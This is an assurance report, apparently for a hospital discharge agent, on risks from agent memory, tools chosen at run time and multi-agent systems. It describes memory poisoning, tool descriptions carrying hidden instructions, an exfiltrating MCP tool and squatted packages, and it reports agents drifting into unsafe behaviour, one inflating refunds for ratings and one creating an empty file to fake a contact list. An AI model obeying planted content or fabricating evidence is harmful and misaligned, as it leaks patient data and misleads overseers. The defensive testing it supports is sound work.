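Newer models remain vulnerable. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tracked planted content from the run in which an agent first read it through to a later, harmless request. It covered 310 cases on 24 combinations of two harnesses, four memory systems and three models. The content survived in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it caused the harm defined for the case, such as sending details of a home's locks and cameras to an outside group. GPT-5.5 was no safer, with harm in 57% and 60% of cases on the two harnesses' own memory systems. These rates assume that the content reaches the agent, and the paper did not estimate how often that would happen.

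### Behaviour that changes with experience

An agent can also get worse when every entry in its memory is accurate and nobody is attacking it. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) simulated an office assistant at a medical practice, with about 4,000 harmless interactions covering 13 overlapping patient histories. Every 200 interactions, they copied the memory and ran the same 40 queries against the copy, storing nothing from the queries. They also ran each query with no memory. They counted a failure only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

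The study compared eight memory designs on simulated data. Among those that searched widely through the whole history, failure rates climbed to between 30% and 50%. The rate for a design that favoured recent entries mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. In a typical failure, a patient with diabetes asks about medication and the reply draws on another patient's records. The researchers chose queries likely to cause failures, so these rates should not be expected on a ward. With a random set of queries, failure rates were lower but followed the same upward trend.

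Checking whether memory makes an agent less safe requires running the same agent without memory, because violations can increase for other reasons. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an agent through a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering the period before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated with or without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive. Similarly, a hospital that only plotted incidents by month could blame the agent's memory for an increase caused by a difficult winter.

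Shao and colleagues studied agents that store lessons from their own work. After a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised its strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) attributes a similar decline to experience of carrying out tasks. This makes sense because a store of successes mostly describes how to finish tasks, with little about when to decline them.

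An agent's behaviour can change suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and checked it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with good ratings. The agent would have passed a test at round 50. In a separate constructed case, a medical agent whose record showed that reassurance earned good feedback told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

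Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original rate. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark covering 36 types of risk, also found that fixed instructions like this were not enough.

On a hospital ward, changes in an agent's memory might look ordinary. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "semantic drift" for the loss of meaning through repeated summarising, as when "blood thinner for three months, then review" becomes "takes a blood thinner". "Procedural drift" is when a poor method becomes a habit. For example, if the transport system fails and the agent gets a car by sending a letter, it may keep sending letters after the system is working again.

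### A false note on the ward

Suppose the agent stores this note: "The community team visits patients from this ward the day after discharge, without a request." The note was true until the team changed its rules. The agent now retrieves it in 5% of its 200 daily runs, or 10 runs a day, and may skip the request for a home visit each time. If staff discover the fault after 14 days, the agent will have retrieved the note in 140 runs. Somebody has to check all 140, even though some of those patients needed no visit and the agent will have ignored the note in other runs.

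The agent also summarises its notes every week. On day 7 it includes the false statement in a short guide to home care, which it retrieves in 20% of runs on every ward. That is 40 runs a day, or another 280 over the remaining seven days. The total could reach 420 if no run used both the note and the guide. Deleting the note would not end the fault, because the agent would still use the guide.

To find these patients, the hospital needs a log of the memory entries each run retrieved. If the log records only actions, a failure to request a visit does not appear in it, and staff have to check all 2,800 runs from the fortnight.

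### Controls and what they cost

Provenance, the record of where an entry came from and how it has changed, helps with repairing an agent's memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) suggests recording the previous version, the source of each update, the reason for it, any conflict with other entries and whether the entry is still valid. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test of seven clean-up procedures on a store containing 30 planted entries. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 on a scale where doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero. It failed completely on false instructions inside an otherwise true note from a trusted source, which a person has to sort out.

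Provenance gets expensive once the agent writes new entries from old ones. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, treat everything the model could see when it wrote an entry as a source of that entry. This is the only safe assumption, since nobody can tell which parts the model used, but it means that deleting a little can remove a lot. If someone deletes a random share *p* of the original messages, an entry written from *f* messages survives with a probability of about

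(1 − *p*)ᶠ

If 1% of messages are deleted (*p*) and each entry draws on 130 messages (*f*), only 27% of such entries survive. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it summarised four messages at a time. Answers were also better with the smaller summaries. A hospital that expects to correct its agent's memory should therefore have the model summarise only a few messages at a time.

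Separation means giving each patient, and perhaps each ward, a store that other runs cannot read. It prevents the leak between the two patients with diabetes and removes the shared memory that MINJA relies on, although an attacker who takes over a colleague's account can still reach that colleague's store. However, the agent then has to learn the same lesson separately on every ward. The hospital could keep one shared store for anonymised lessons about process, as its delegation policy already allows, and guard that store more closely, particularly if other agents can write to it.

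An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts. With a seven-day limit, the false note about home visits would have affected 70 runs instead of 140, provided the weekly guide did not renew it. True notes expire too, and the agent must then relearn them. If the source gives an expiry date, the software should keep it. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that reads a temporary payment instruction valid until 30 June, stores it without the date and follows it on 13 July.

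Automated review of entries before they are written to memory has a poor record. Sunil and colleagues scored each proposed entry for trustworthiness and stored only those that passed. In one run with GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 entries, so the agent learned nothing. In another with Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with a perfect score, 54 of which were planted. *MemPoison* (2026) found that such checks are much less effective against attacks that are less direct than a plainly corrupted record. Human review is more dependable if people have time for it. At one note per run and one minute per note, it would take the hospital three hours and 20 minutes a day.

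Snapshots let the hospital return the agent's memory to an earlier state. *ChronoMem* (2026) keeps a permanent log of every write and copies of the whole memory, so it can restore an earlier version without replaying the log. Going back 14 days would remove the false note and the guide, along with up to 2,800 other notes. It would not recall a letter already sent or arrange a missed visit. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) mentions MemTX, a system that addresses part of this problem by blocking irreversible actions while the memories behind them are unconfirmed, though this makes the agent wait.

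Instead of going back, the hospital can remove only the bad entries, but agents asked to do this themselves are unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of poisoned cases. They did so without losing legitimate memories in only 56.1% of cases. With GPT-5.5 and the same memory system, repair without such losses succeeded in 93% of cases under one harness and 24% under the other. A supplier's repair figures are therefore of little use to the hospital unless they come from the same combination of model, memory system and harness that the hospital uses.

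Snapshots also conflict with the hospital's rule that patient details must be deleted when the episode of care ends, because every old copy still contains them. Ameur and colleagues address this by encrypting each entry with a key that depends on the keys of its sources, so that destroying one source key makes the source and everything written from it unreadable, including in backups. An attacker who had all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 supposedly forgotten secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had its own independent key, and none when the keys were linked.

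### Switching memory off

Instead of doing all this work, the hospital could turn persistent memory off, and the experiments give that option some support. Without memory, the models in Shao and colleagues' constructed cases showed no unsafe behaviour. Memory is also not always very useful. In one set of episodes in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent retrieved the correct stored value 55 times but acted on it only 30 times.

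The hospital loses continuity. The agent would repeat yesterday's failed bookings, and planning for a discharge that takes a week to arrange would restart from scratch each morning. Staff would have to supply the preferences and exceptions again.

If stored notes prevent ten failed bookings a day and each failure takes staff three minutes to handle, memory saves half an hour a day, much less than the three hours and 20 minutes that reviewing the notes would take. For the discharge agent, it is better to start with memory off and have staff put the ten most useful lessons in the prompt, then retest it as a new version. Leaving memory off is also better when each job is self-contained, or when a wrong memory could do serious harm and nobody has time to check entries. A personal assistant that works with one person for years is different, because much of its value comes from what it has stored.

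An agent can carry information from one run to the next even with its memory store switched off. If it writes "home visit arranged" in a patient's record and reads the record again the next day, the record serves as its memory. Clinicians can at least see and correct that entry, but an assessor should still ask which outside systems the agent both writes to and reads from.

### Tests to ask for

If the hospital keeps the memory on, an assessor can begin by seeding a copy of the system with wrong entries. Testers might use 30, of which ten are out of date, ten are false and ten are hidden in material such as scanned letters. The hidden ones should reach the memory through the agent's normal work, as they did in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, because placing them directly in the store would skip any check made when the agent writes to memory. The store should also hold a realistic number of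 correct notes, and some of the test requests should assume that an outdated fact is still true. The results should show how many wrong entries the agent stored, later retrieved and acted on, and how many of those actions another safeguard stopped.

Testing an agent with older copies of its memory can reveal gradual change, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method is easy to adapt for this. The tester copies the memory as it stood after 30, 90 and 180 days, then runs the same 40 queries on each copy and on an empty memory, without letting the agent store anything. This takes 160 runs, fewer than the agent completes in a day. Before launch there is no old memory to copy, so the supplier has to create one by running the agent through simulated cases, and 90 days' worth takes 18,000 runs. Each simulated history shows only one way the memory might develop, so several shorter histories may reveal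 more than one long one. The refund case is a reason to repeat the queries after unusual events as well as at fixed dates.

To check deletion, testers give the agent an invented fact about an invented patient, such as the code for a key safe, and let it work and summarise for a week. They then delete the fact and search for it in the notes, summaries, search index, logs and backups. They should read the files themselves, because Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, a widely used memory system, wrote the text of a deleted memory into its own history table. They should also make requests that would draw on the fact indirectly, and confirm that unrelated notes have survived. An agent's statement that it has forgotten something is not evidence of deletion. Ohrimenko showed Copilot telling a user that it would not retain a fact, then referring to it later because it was still in the chat history.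 Research offers limited help with these checks, since *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that work on recovery deals almost entirely with removing information from model weights, and rarely with tracing and deleting a fact throughout an agent's stored memory.

Replaying an agent's runs from a snapshot shows what effect a particular memory had. For the false note about home visits, testers would restore the memory from the day before the note appeared and repeat the affected runs in a copy of the hospital's systems, with and without the note. Each run needs several repeats because the agent's choices vary even when its memory is the same. If a request for a visit disappears only when the note is present, staff should phone that patient first. The hospital can replay the runs only if it has kept the original inputs, the replies from each tool and access to the same model version. If the supplier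 has withdrawn that version, staff will have to phone every patient on the list.

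## Checking tools and components chosen while the agent runs

To replay a run, the hospital also needs the tools the agent used, some of which the agent may have chosen only after the run began. In most software, developers choose the components before release. Most programs rely on packages, which are pieces of code that other people wrote. Before a release, the developers record the exact version of each package in a lock file, usually with a hash of its contents. They also list the packages in a software bill of materials and scan the list against public databases of known vulnerabilities. The released program then uses the versions they checked, and users get a new version of a package only when the developers release again.

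In the middle of a job, an agent may pick a tool, a data source, another agent, or a package for a script it has just written. It may also load a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of task. Some harnesses choose the model during the run, for instance by sending easy letters to a cheaper one. The hospital's 520 clean drafts are no evidence about letters that a different model writes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the combination of components behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

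### One selection, step by step

Suppose a patient needs a walking frame at home and none of the discharge agent's standard tools can order one, so the agent looks for a tool that can.

1. **Discovery.** The agent's software asks each connected MCP server for its list of tools, or searches a public registry. Someone may have published a tool whose name closely resembles that of the real equipment service, a trick known as squatting. If two tools have exactly the same name, the software may call the wrong one.
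2. **Reading the description.** The name, description and input fields of each tool enter the model's context. The model cannot see the code behind them. A description may be false, or may contain instructions to the model, such as a rule that it must call this tool before any other.
3. **Choice.** The model picks a tool. It may favour the one with the most persuasive wording or the one at the top of the list.
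4. **Call.** The software sends the patient's address and the type of frame. The supplier may have changed the code since the hospital approved it, and the code may load further packages as it runs.
5. **Result.** The reply enters the context alongside the agent's own instructions. It could carry a hidden instruction to send the patient's record somewhere. It could also give the wrong delivery date, which a filter for hidden instructions would not notice.

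*MCPGuard* (2025) describes a fact-of-the-day tool that was altered to send the user's chat history to an attacker's phone number while still supplying harmless trivia. A tester who checked only the trivia would have passed the tool. *MCPGuard* calls the attack a real-world example, but the security company Invariant Labs disclosed it, and it may have been a demonstration without victims.

### Counting the configurations

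The discharge agent may or may not use each of its eight optional tools in a run, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tool sets, ignoring order and version. A run that uses all eight once each can call them in 8! = 40,320 orders. If each tool has an old and a new version, it can be in one of three states in a run (unused, old or new), which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, still ignoring order.

If testers spread 520 runs evenly over the 256 sets, each set would get about two. To support a claim of "fewer than 1 in 100" for each set separately, they would need 299 clean runs per set, or 76,544 in total, which is more than the 73,000 live runs the agent completes in a year.

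Test results for one set of tools don't reliably predict results for another, because a tool can affect steps that don't use it. The agent might order medicines correctly in every test where its only optional tool is the bus timetable. If it also uses a tool that imports letters from other hospitals, text written by strangers enters its context before it orders anything and could change what it orders.

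The hospital can reduce the work by assuming that tools cause trouble only alone or in pairs. Testers would then cover 37 sets: the run with no optional tools, the eight single tools and the 28 pairs. This takes 11,063 runs, about eight weeks of the agent's normal workload. The tests would miss any fault that needs three or more tools, so the assurance case has to state the assumption. Removing optional tools can save more work. Each removal halves the number of possible sets, and an agent with three optional tools has only eight. If the agent can search a public registry, no test plan can cover all the possible sets.

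### How wording sways the choice

An agent's choice between similar tools can depend on their descriptions and the order in which they are listed. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one. In one test, they added a sentence calling that tool the most effective for the purpose and urging the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then called the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly called the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%.

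Newer models are also sensitive to small details in how a tool is described. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, on requests such as sending an email, changing one detail at a time and varying the order of the tools. With two tools on offer, renaming one tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" reduced its share of the choices to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. The tools' capabilities also affected the choice. When a request included a copy to a second person and only one tool could accept that, all five models chose that tool even when it was listed second. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, so agents that use it may choose differently.

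The agent could stop using a tool the hospital had tested thoroughly because a rival tool appeared with a better-named field, even though neither the tested tool nor the model had changed. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists tool descriptions packed with search terms or with words such as "recommended".

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found similar biases in seven older models choosing among groups of five interchangeable tools. It proposes filtering out irrelevant tools and choosing at random among the rest. This is fair to suppliers but unhelpful for safety, because the hospital would need evidence about all five tools instead of one. If two approved tools do the same job, removing one is better. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends writing all tool descriptions in a standard format without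 persuasive language, which the hospital can do for the tools it keeps.

### Packages that do not exist

An agent that writes code may name a package that does not exist. An attacker who predicts the name can publish a malicious package under it and wait for someone to install it. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist.

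Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named were invented. The one open-weight model, at 4.8%, was within the range of the commercial models. 104 invented names were common to all five models, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. Outsiders cannot register some names, because the registries reserve or prohibit them.

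About six months later, Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. At least one of those packages contained malware, and some of the others may have been defensive registrations by researchers.

Suppose the discharge agent writes ten short scripts a day, each naming three packages. If 4% of the names are invented, that is about 440 a year. Most of these installations would fail. But if strangers have registered 1% of the invented names, the agent would install about four of their packages a year. Spracklen and colleagues note that checking whether a package exists is no protection, because the attacker has already registered it.

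Techniques meant to make models invent fewer package names help only partly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested several on eight models, some of them very small. Retrieval, which gives the model reference material before it answers, cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, but another technique raised it to 32.3%. The hospital would do better to restrict the agent to an internal store of packages that staff have reviewed. An invented name would then fail to install, even if someone had registered a package under that name elsewhere.

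### Changes after approval

A review of a tool can go out of date quickly. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, the wording or destination had changed while every identifier stayed the same. These included 370 servers that had moved to a different host. Most of the moves were probably routine, but the registry cannot distinguish a supplier's move from a hijacking. It also does not record the tools' definitions, so these figures leave out changes in what the tools do.

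Those figures cover up to eleven months and only servers that had published more than one version. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) covers a wider group of 19,099 entries over 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way, and the descriptions of 3.3% had changed. The changes were concentrated in a few servers. Among servers observed often enough to assess, three-quarters never changed.

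Comparing a fresh hash of every tool description with the stored one finds every change. Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch only about 20% of description changes among servers already seen, because few of them had any earlier change to rank them by. The hospital has only eight tools, so it can compare all the hashes before each run. It should hash the full definitions that the servers send, because the registry's descriptions are only short summaries.

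A tool's behaviour can change even if its version number does not. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same inputs to 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although their versions had not changed. If each of the hospital's eight tools independently had the same 7 in 59 chance of changing, the chance of at least one changing in eleven weeks would be 1 − (52/59)⁸, or about 64%. Tools on the same server tend to change together, which would lower the figure.

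Servers can also disappear. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 41.6% of 464 internet-facing MCP servers were gone at the next measurement, three days later. Servers found by searching the internet include many short-lived projects, and a contracted supplier should be more reliable. But an agent free to look for a replacement may turn to an untested tool whenever its usual one is down.

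A clean vulnerability scan is weaker evidence of security for MCP servers than for long-established packages. In February 2026, *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed only 24 of 119 candidate records in the public database as MCP vulnerabilities. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 53 across 45 servers by also searching the projects' own security notices. Padilla tested 414 live servers directly and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. A server may therefore have no entry in the database because nobody has tested it.

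Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code, so popularity is little help either. The scan of 14,353 servers found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, although it could have missed disguised ones. After correction for false alarms, about 6.8% of the servers were open to the network without authentication, so an assessor with limited time should check for that first.

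### What each remedy proves

| Remedy | What it shows | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Someone reviewed every tool the agent can use | Changes since the review, and bad combinations | Reviewers' time, and jobs that wait for a new tool |
| Pinned and signed versions | The code is the reviewed version from the expected publisher | Whether the code is safe | Security fixes arrive later |
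| Bill of materials for each run | Which components took part | Whether they behaved correctly | Collecting details from suppliers |
| Checks on every call | The request and reply met written rules | Errors that the rules do not cover | Delay, and good calls wrongly blocked |
| Isolation | A limit on what the tool could reach | Whether its answer was right | Set-up work, and tools that need wider access |

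An approved list should name versions as well as tools, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. If each of the eight tools changes twice a year and each review takes half a day, the hospital needs eight working days a year to keep its list current. Kraishan would also require new approval whenever a server moves to a different host. The agent's software can detect the move by storing the old address and comparing it with the current one.

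Pinning works best for a tool that runs on the hospital's own computers, where staff can compare the installed files with the reviewed ones. A remote tool runs on the supplier's computers, so the hospital sees only its definition and replies. The hospital can pin the definition but has to rely on the contract or behavioural checks for the rest. A signature shows who published the code, but a genuine publisher can still sign a faulty update.

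A bill of materials for each run is most useful to the hospital after something has gone wrong. Suppose a supplier announces that one version of its equipment tool mixed up addresses. Staff could use the bills for individual runs to identify the patients whose deliveries they should check, whereas a bill written at release would show only that the agent could have used the tool. At 20 kilobytes each, a year's bills would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, so storage is not an obstacle.

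Checks on every call are usually simple rules, such as refusing to send a diagnosis to a transport tool or rejecting a delivery date in the past. Chen, Zhang and colleagues add a check on the tool itself. When the hospital approves a tool, the software stores the tool's replies to a large set of test inputs. Before later use, it sends a secret random sample of those inputs to each candidate tool, compares the replies with the stored ones and selects the closest match. If nothing matches well enough, or two candidates are too close to separate, it refuses to choose. When the genuine tool is among *N* candidates, the closest match is correct with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the number of test inputs *m* satisfies

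*m* > (2/*γ*²) ln(2*N*/*δ*)

Here *γ* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much more an impostor's replies differ from the stored ones than the genuine tool's do. With nine candidates, a 5% error limit and *γ* = 0.5, 48 inputs are enough. Having 90 candidates would raise this to only 66. But detecting an impostor that differs only slightly (*γ* = 0.1) would take almost 1,200 inputs, even with nine candidates. The formula assumes that replies to different inputs are independent, so it doesn't apply to tools whose answers depend on earlier calls.

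The researchers tested the method on an agent given 16 tasks, after replacing tools with altered versions that kept the same descriptions. The check reduced the number of tasks affected by corrupted data from 15 to nine. The agent's task success rate was the same with and without the check, so a hospital that counted only completed jobs would have missed the corruption. Two altered tools always passed because none of the test inputs triggered the difference. The method would also miss a tool that, like the trivia tool, gives correct answers while copying the data elsewhere. The hospital cannot test an ordering tool by placing dozens of real orders, so it would need a test mode from the supplier.

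Isolation limits what data a tool can copy. The hospital can run a local tool in a closed environment with no access to other files and a connection to only one outside address. For a remote tool, the hospital can limit the data it sends. An equipment supplier that receives only an address and a type of frame cannot leak a diagnosis. Testers can check these limits with ordinary software tests, whichever tool the agent chooses. But isolation does not prevent wrong answers, such as a dose converter with no network access turning 5 mg into 50 mg.

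### Whether to allow run-time selection

The Australian Signals Directorate's rules confine agents to low-risk tasks and approved tools, so an agent can still choose during a run, but only among tools that someone has examined. For consequential work, a hospital could go further and fix the tool for every step. The argument for this is that evidence covers only the combinations that testers tried, and the available tools change faster than anyone can test them. A hospital also gains little from novelty, since its patients need much the same equipment and transport from week to week.

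Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead consider an agent that searches a large open registry, and try to make its choice safer at the moment of use. Their seven changed tools support this approach, because a fixed list also needs checks during the run. Some work also depends on free choice. A coding agent may need a package that nobody foresaw, and a long approval process might not be worth the delay if the agent works in an isolated copy and a programmer reviews the result.

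The two sides disagree mainly about whether enforced limits can contain the harm from a bad tool. Limits can often contain theft or damage to other systems, but they cannot contain the harm from people acting on a bad tool's answer that nobody checks. The right rule therefore depends on the task, and one agent may need several.

The hospital should decide in advance which tool and version the discharge agent uses for anything that affects medicines. The agent can choose among approved tools for transport and equipment, where staff can correct a mistake before the patient leaves. It could also try an unfamiliar bus timetable in isolation, since the likely harm is a long wait. It should never search a public registry for a tool that receives patient details. If an approved tool is unavailable, the agent should hand the task to a nurse instead of looking for a substitute.

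### Records for a single run

Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but does not specify which fields to record for tool calls. These requirements will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Six months may be too short if an attack develops gradually. Keeping logs longer means keeping patient details longer, so the hospital should restrict access to those details and store them separately from the technical records.

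For any run, an assessor should be able to obtain:

- the tools on offer, in the order the model saw them, with the full text of their names, descriptions and input fields
- the tool chosen at each step, with its version, publisher, signature and network address
- every package, skill, data source, model and other agent that the run used, with versions or hashes where they exist
- each request as sent and each reply as it entered the context
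- the result of every check, including blocked calls and the name of anyone who overrode a block
- the limits in force on files, network access and data

The assessor can test this by picking a run from four months ago that used an optional tool and asking for the complete set. The set needs to include the tool description the model received during that run, rather than the supplier's current one. Without the original text, nobody can tell whether the description misled the agent.

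## Checking agents that work with other agents

The record of a run also names the other agents that took part. For the discharge agent, these are the pharmacy, transport and community care agents. Even if all four agents had sound individual assurance cases, the hospital would still know little about how they behave together.

In an invented example, the transport agent confirms a car only when the medicines are ready, so that no driver has to wait. The pharmacy agent packs the medicines only when a car has a confirmed time, so that chilled drugs don't sit in a bag all afternoon. Both rules are sensible, and each agent passed its tests because the testers' stand-in for the other agent always sent the confirmation. Once the hospital connects the real agents, each waits for the other and the patient remains in hospital.

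*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes similar faults. Two agents may pass a task back and forth forever. An agent may also write a report from a database before another agent has confirmed that the data is complete.

Agents can cause such trouble without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues call a system multi-agent if it has two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows, and a file they can all read is enough. The pharmacy and transport agents may never contact each other, but if both take the discharge date from the same record and one changes it, that will alter what the other does.

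### How quickly the links multiply

A group of *n* agents contains

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs. The hospital's four agents form 6 pairs. If it added 16 more, for jobs such as booking scans and ordering meals, the 20 agents would form 190. Supporting a claim of "fewer than 1 in 100" takes 299 clean runs, so testing every pair to that standard would take 1,794 runs for four agents and 56,810 for 20. Those tests would still miss faults that need three agents, and 20 agents form 1,140 different trios.

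Sending every message through one coordinating agent reduces the 190 possible channels to 19, but it doesn't separate agents that share a record.

Few organisations have 20 connected agents. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that many had several agents but few had deliberately connected them. Where a customer-service system used more than one agent, a router usually passed the whole query to a specialist in a single handover, which left little room for misunderstanding. The main exception was coding, where one agent may give parts of a job to several worker agents. The consultation also found that agents working for different employees could interact by accident through a shared calendar, document or codebase, and that a firm may not know when this has happened. It covered selected firms and produced no counts.

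### Who can act

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Hospital example | Problems that first appear here | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Discharge agents on two wards, both run by the hospital | Misread handovers, and errors that spread | The hospital, for everything |
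| Several organisations share rules | A care company's agent works with the hospital's under a contract | Conflicting interests, and agents that the hospital cannot inspect | Each organisation for its own agents, and the contract or shared platform for what passes between them |
| Open environment | The agent deals with an unknown supplier's agent online | False identities, and failures across a whole population of agents | The hospital for its own agents, and standards bodies and other collective efforts for the rest |

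The problems accumulate from tier to tier, so a hospital in the second tier also has those of the first. Its tier depends on what it connects its agents to, and it can move up without noticing. For example, the discharge agent writes to family doctors. If a practice starts using an agent to read its post, the system then includes an agent that the hospital has never assessed. An "organisation" in this scheme can also be a department with its own authority, so a hospital pharmacy that sets its own rules may need a written agreement with the wards.

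In an open environment, an organisation can either restrict its agent to a few harmless actions or join voluntary schemes for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues consider the infrastructure for those schemes largely immature. They cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is nearly 90 agents per owner, so 50 agents that recommend a supplier could all belong to that supplier. A hospital has good reason to keep an agent that handles patient details out of open environments.

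### Misread handovers

Many failures happen without a hostile or faulty agent. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, Cemri and colleagues attributed about a third of failures to miscoordination between agents. Agents withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, drifted off the task or acted against their own stated reasoning.

Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without a departure airport or a class of travel. Most people who travel for the company are executives from head office, so the booking agent fills in the missing details to match their usual trips and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the agents use a form instead, the departure field is visibly empty and the booking agent stops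 to ask.

Two sides can read the same form differently. In another of their examples, a buyer's agent sends an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. The form is valid, and each agent's log would look correct. Two organisations therefore have to agree on both the name and the meaning of each field, and test the agreement with values that could be misread, such as a date that is valid with either the day or the month first.

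Engineers can also state rules about the order of events precisely enough for software to check. Allegrini and colleagues define 16 such properties for the agent that coordinates a job and 14 for the life of each task within it. They write the first as

AG(*Req* → AF *Resp*)

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and AF means "eventually, whichever way the run goes", so the formula requires that every request eventually receives a response. Other properties require one step to come before another, such as calculating risk before investing. A program called a model checker could explore every state of a formal model of the hospital's two waiting rules and find the deadlock without running the real system. The result would apply only to the coordination rules. If the pharmacy agent replies "packed" when it has packed nothing, the real system no longer matches the model.

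### Agents with different interests

Suppose the agents on three wards are each told to free beds before noon. Each reserves more cars than it needs, in case some discharges come early, and by 8 a.m. the fleet has none left. The agents haven't misunderstood one another, but each is serving its own ward. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes this kind of conflict from miscoordination, which occurs between agents with the same aim, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate in a way that harms other people.

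Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a test of the first kind by Piatti and colleagues. Groups of language models shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, and decided how much to take. With neutral instructions, the models exhausted it quickly in most rounds, even though a sustainable strategy was available. A ward that programmed its own agent to show restraint would get fewer cars, so whoever runs the booking system has to set a quota for all three.

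Collusion can be harder to detect because the agents may not need to communicate. When German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36%, according to research by Assad and colleagues that Reid and colleagues cite. The programs had no explicit means of communicating with each other. They were not language models, but simulations have produced similar behaviour in language-model agents. If care companies used agents to bid for home visits, the hospital could read every message and find nothing wrong. To detect collusion, it would have to compare all the bids over time, which only the buyer, a platform or a regulator may be able to do.

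### Errors that spread

A mistake by one agent becomes the next agent's input. Reid and colleagues report an experiment by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents, including the critic, corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Agents can also come to treat the error as fact. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, four agents were organising an event in mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.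 The error spread even though the agents ran on different companies' models.

In *When collaboration fails* (2026), another study that Reid and colleagues cite, Kraidia and colleagues put one persuasive, hostile agent into debates between language models. The groups' accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of the agents moved towards a false answer. A system that decides by discussion therefore needs tests with a persuasive agent arguing for a false answer, since tests with only honest agents would overstate its accuracy.

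### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

One response to these errors is to add reviewers. Suppose three agents check every medicine order and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

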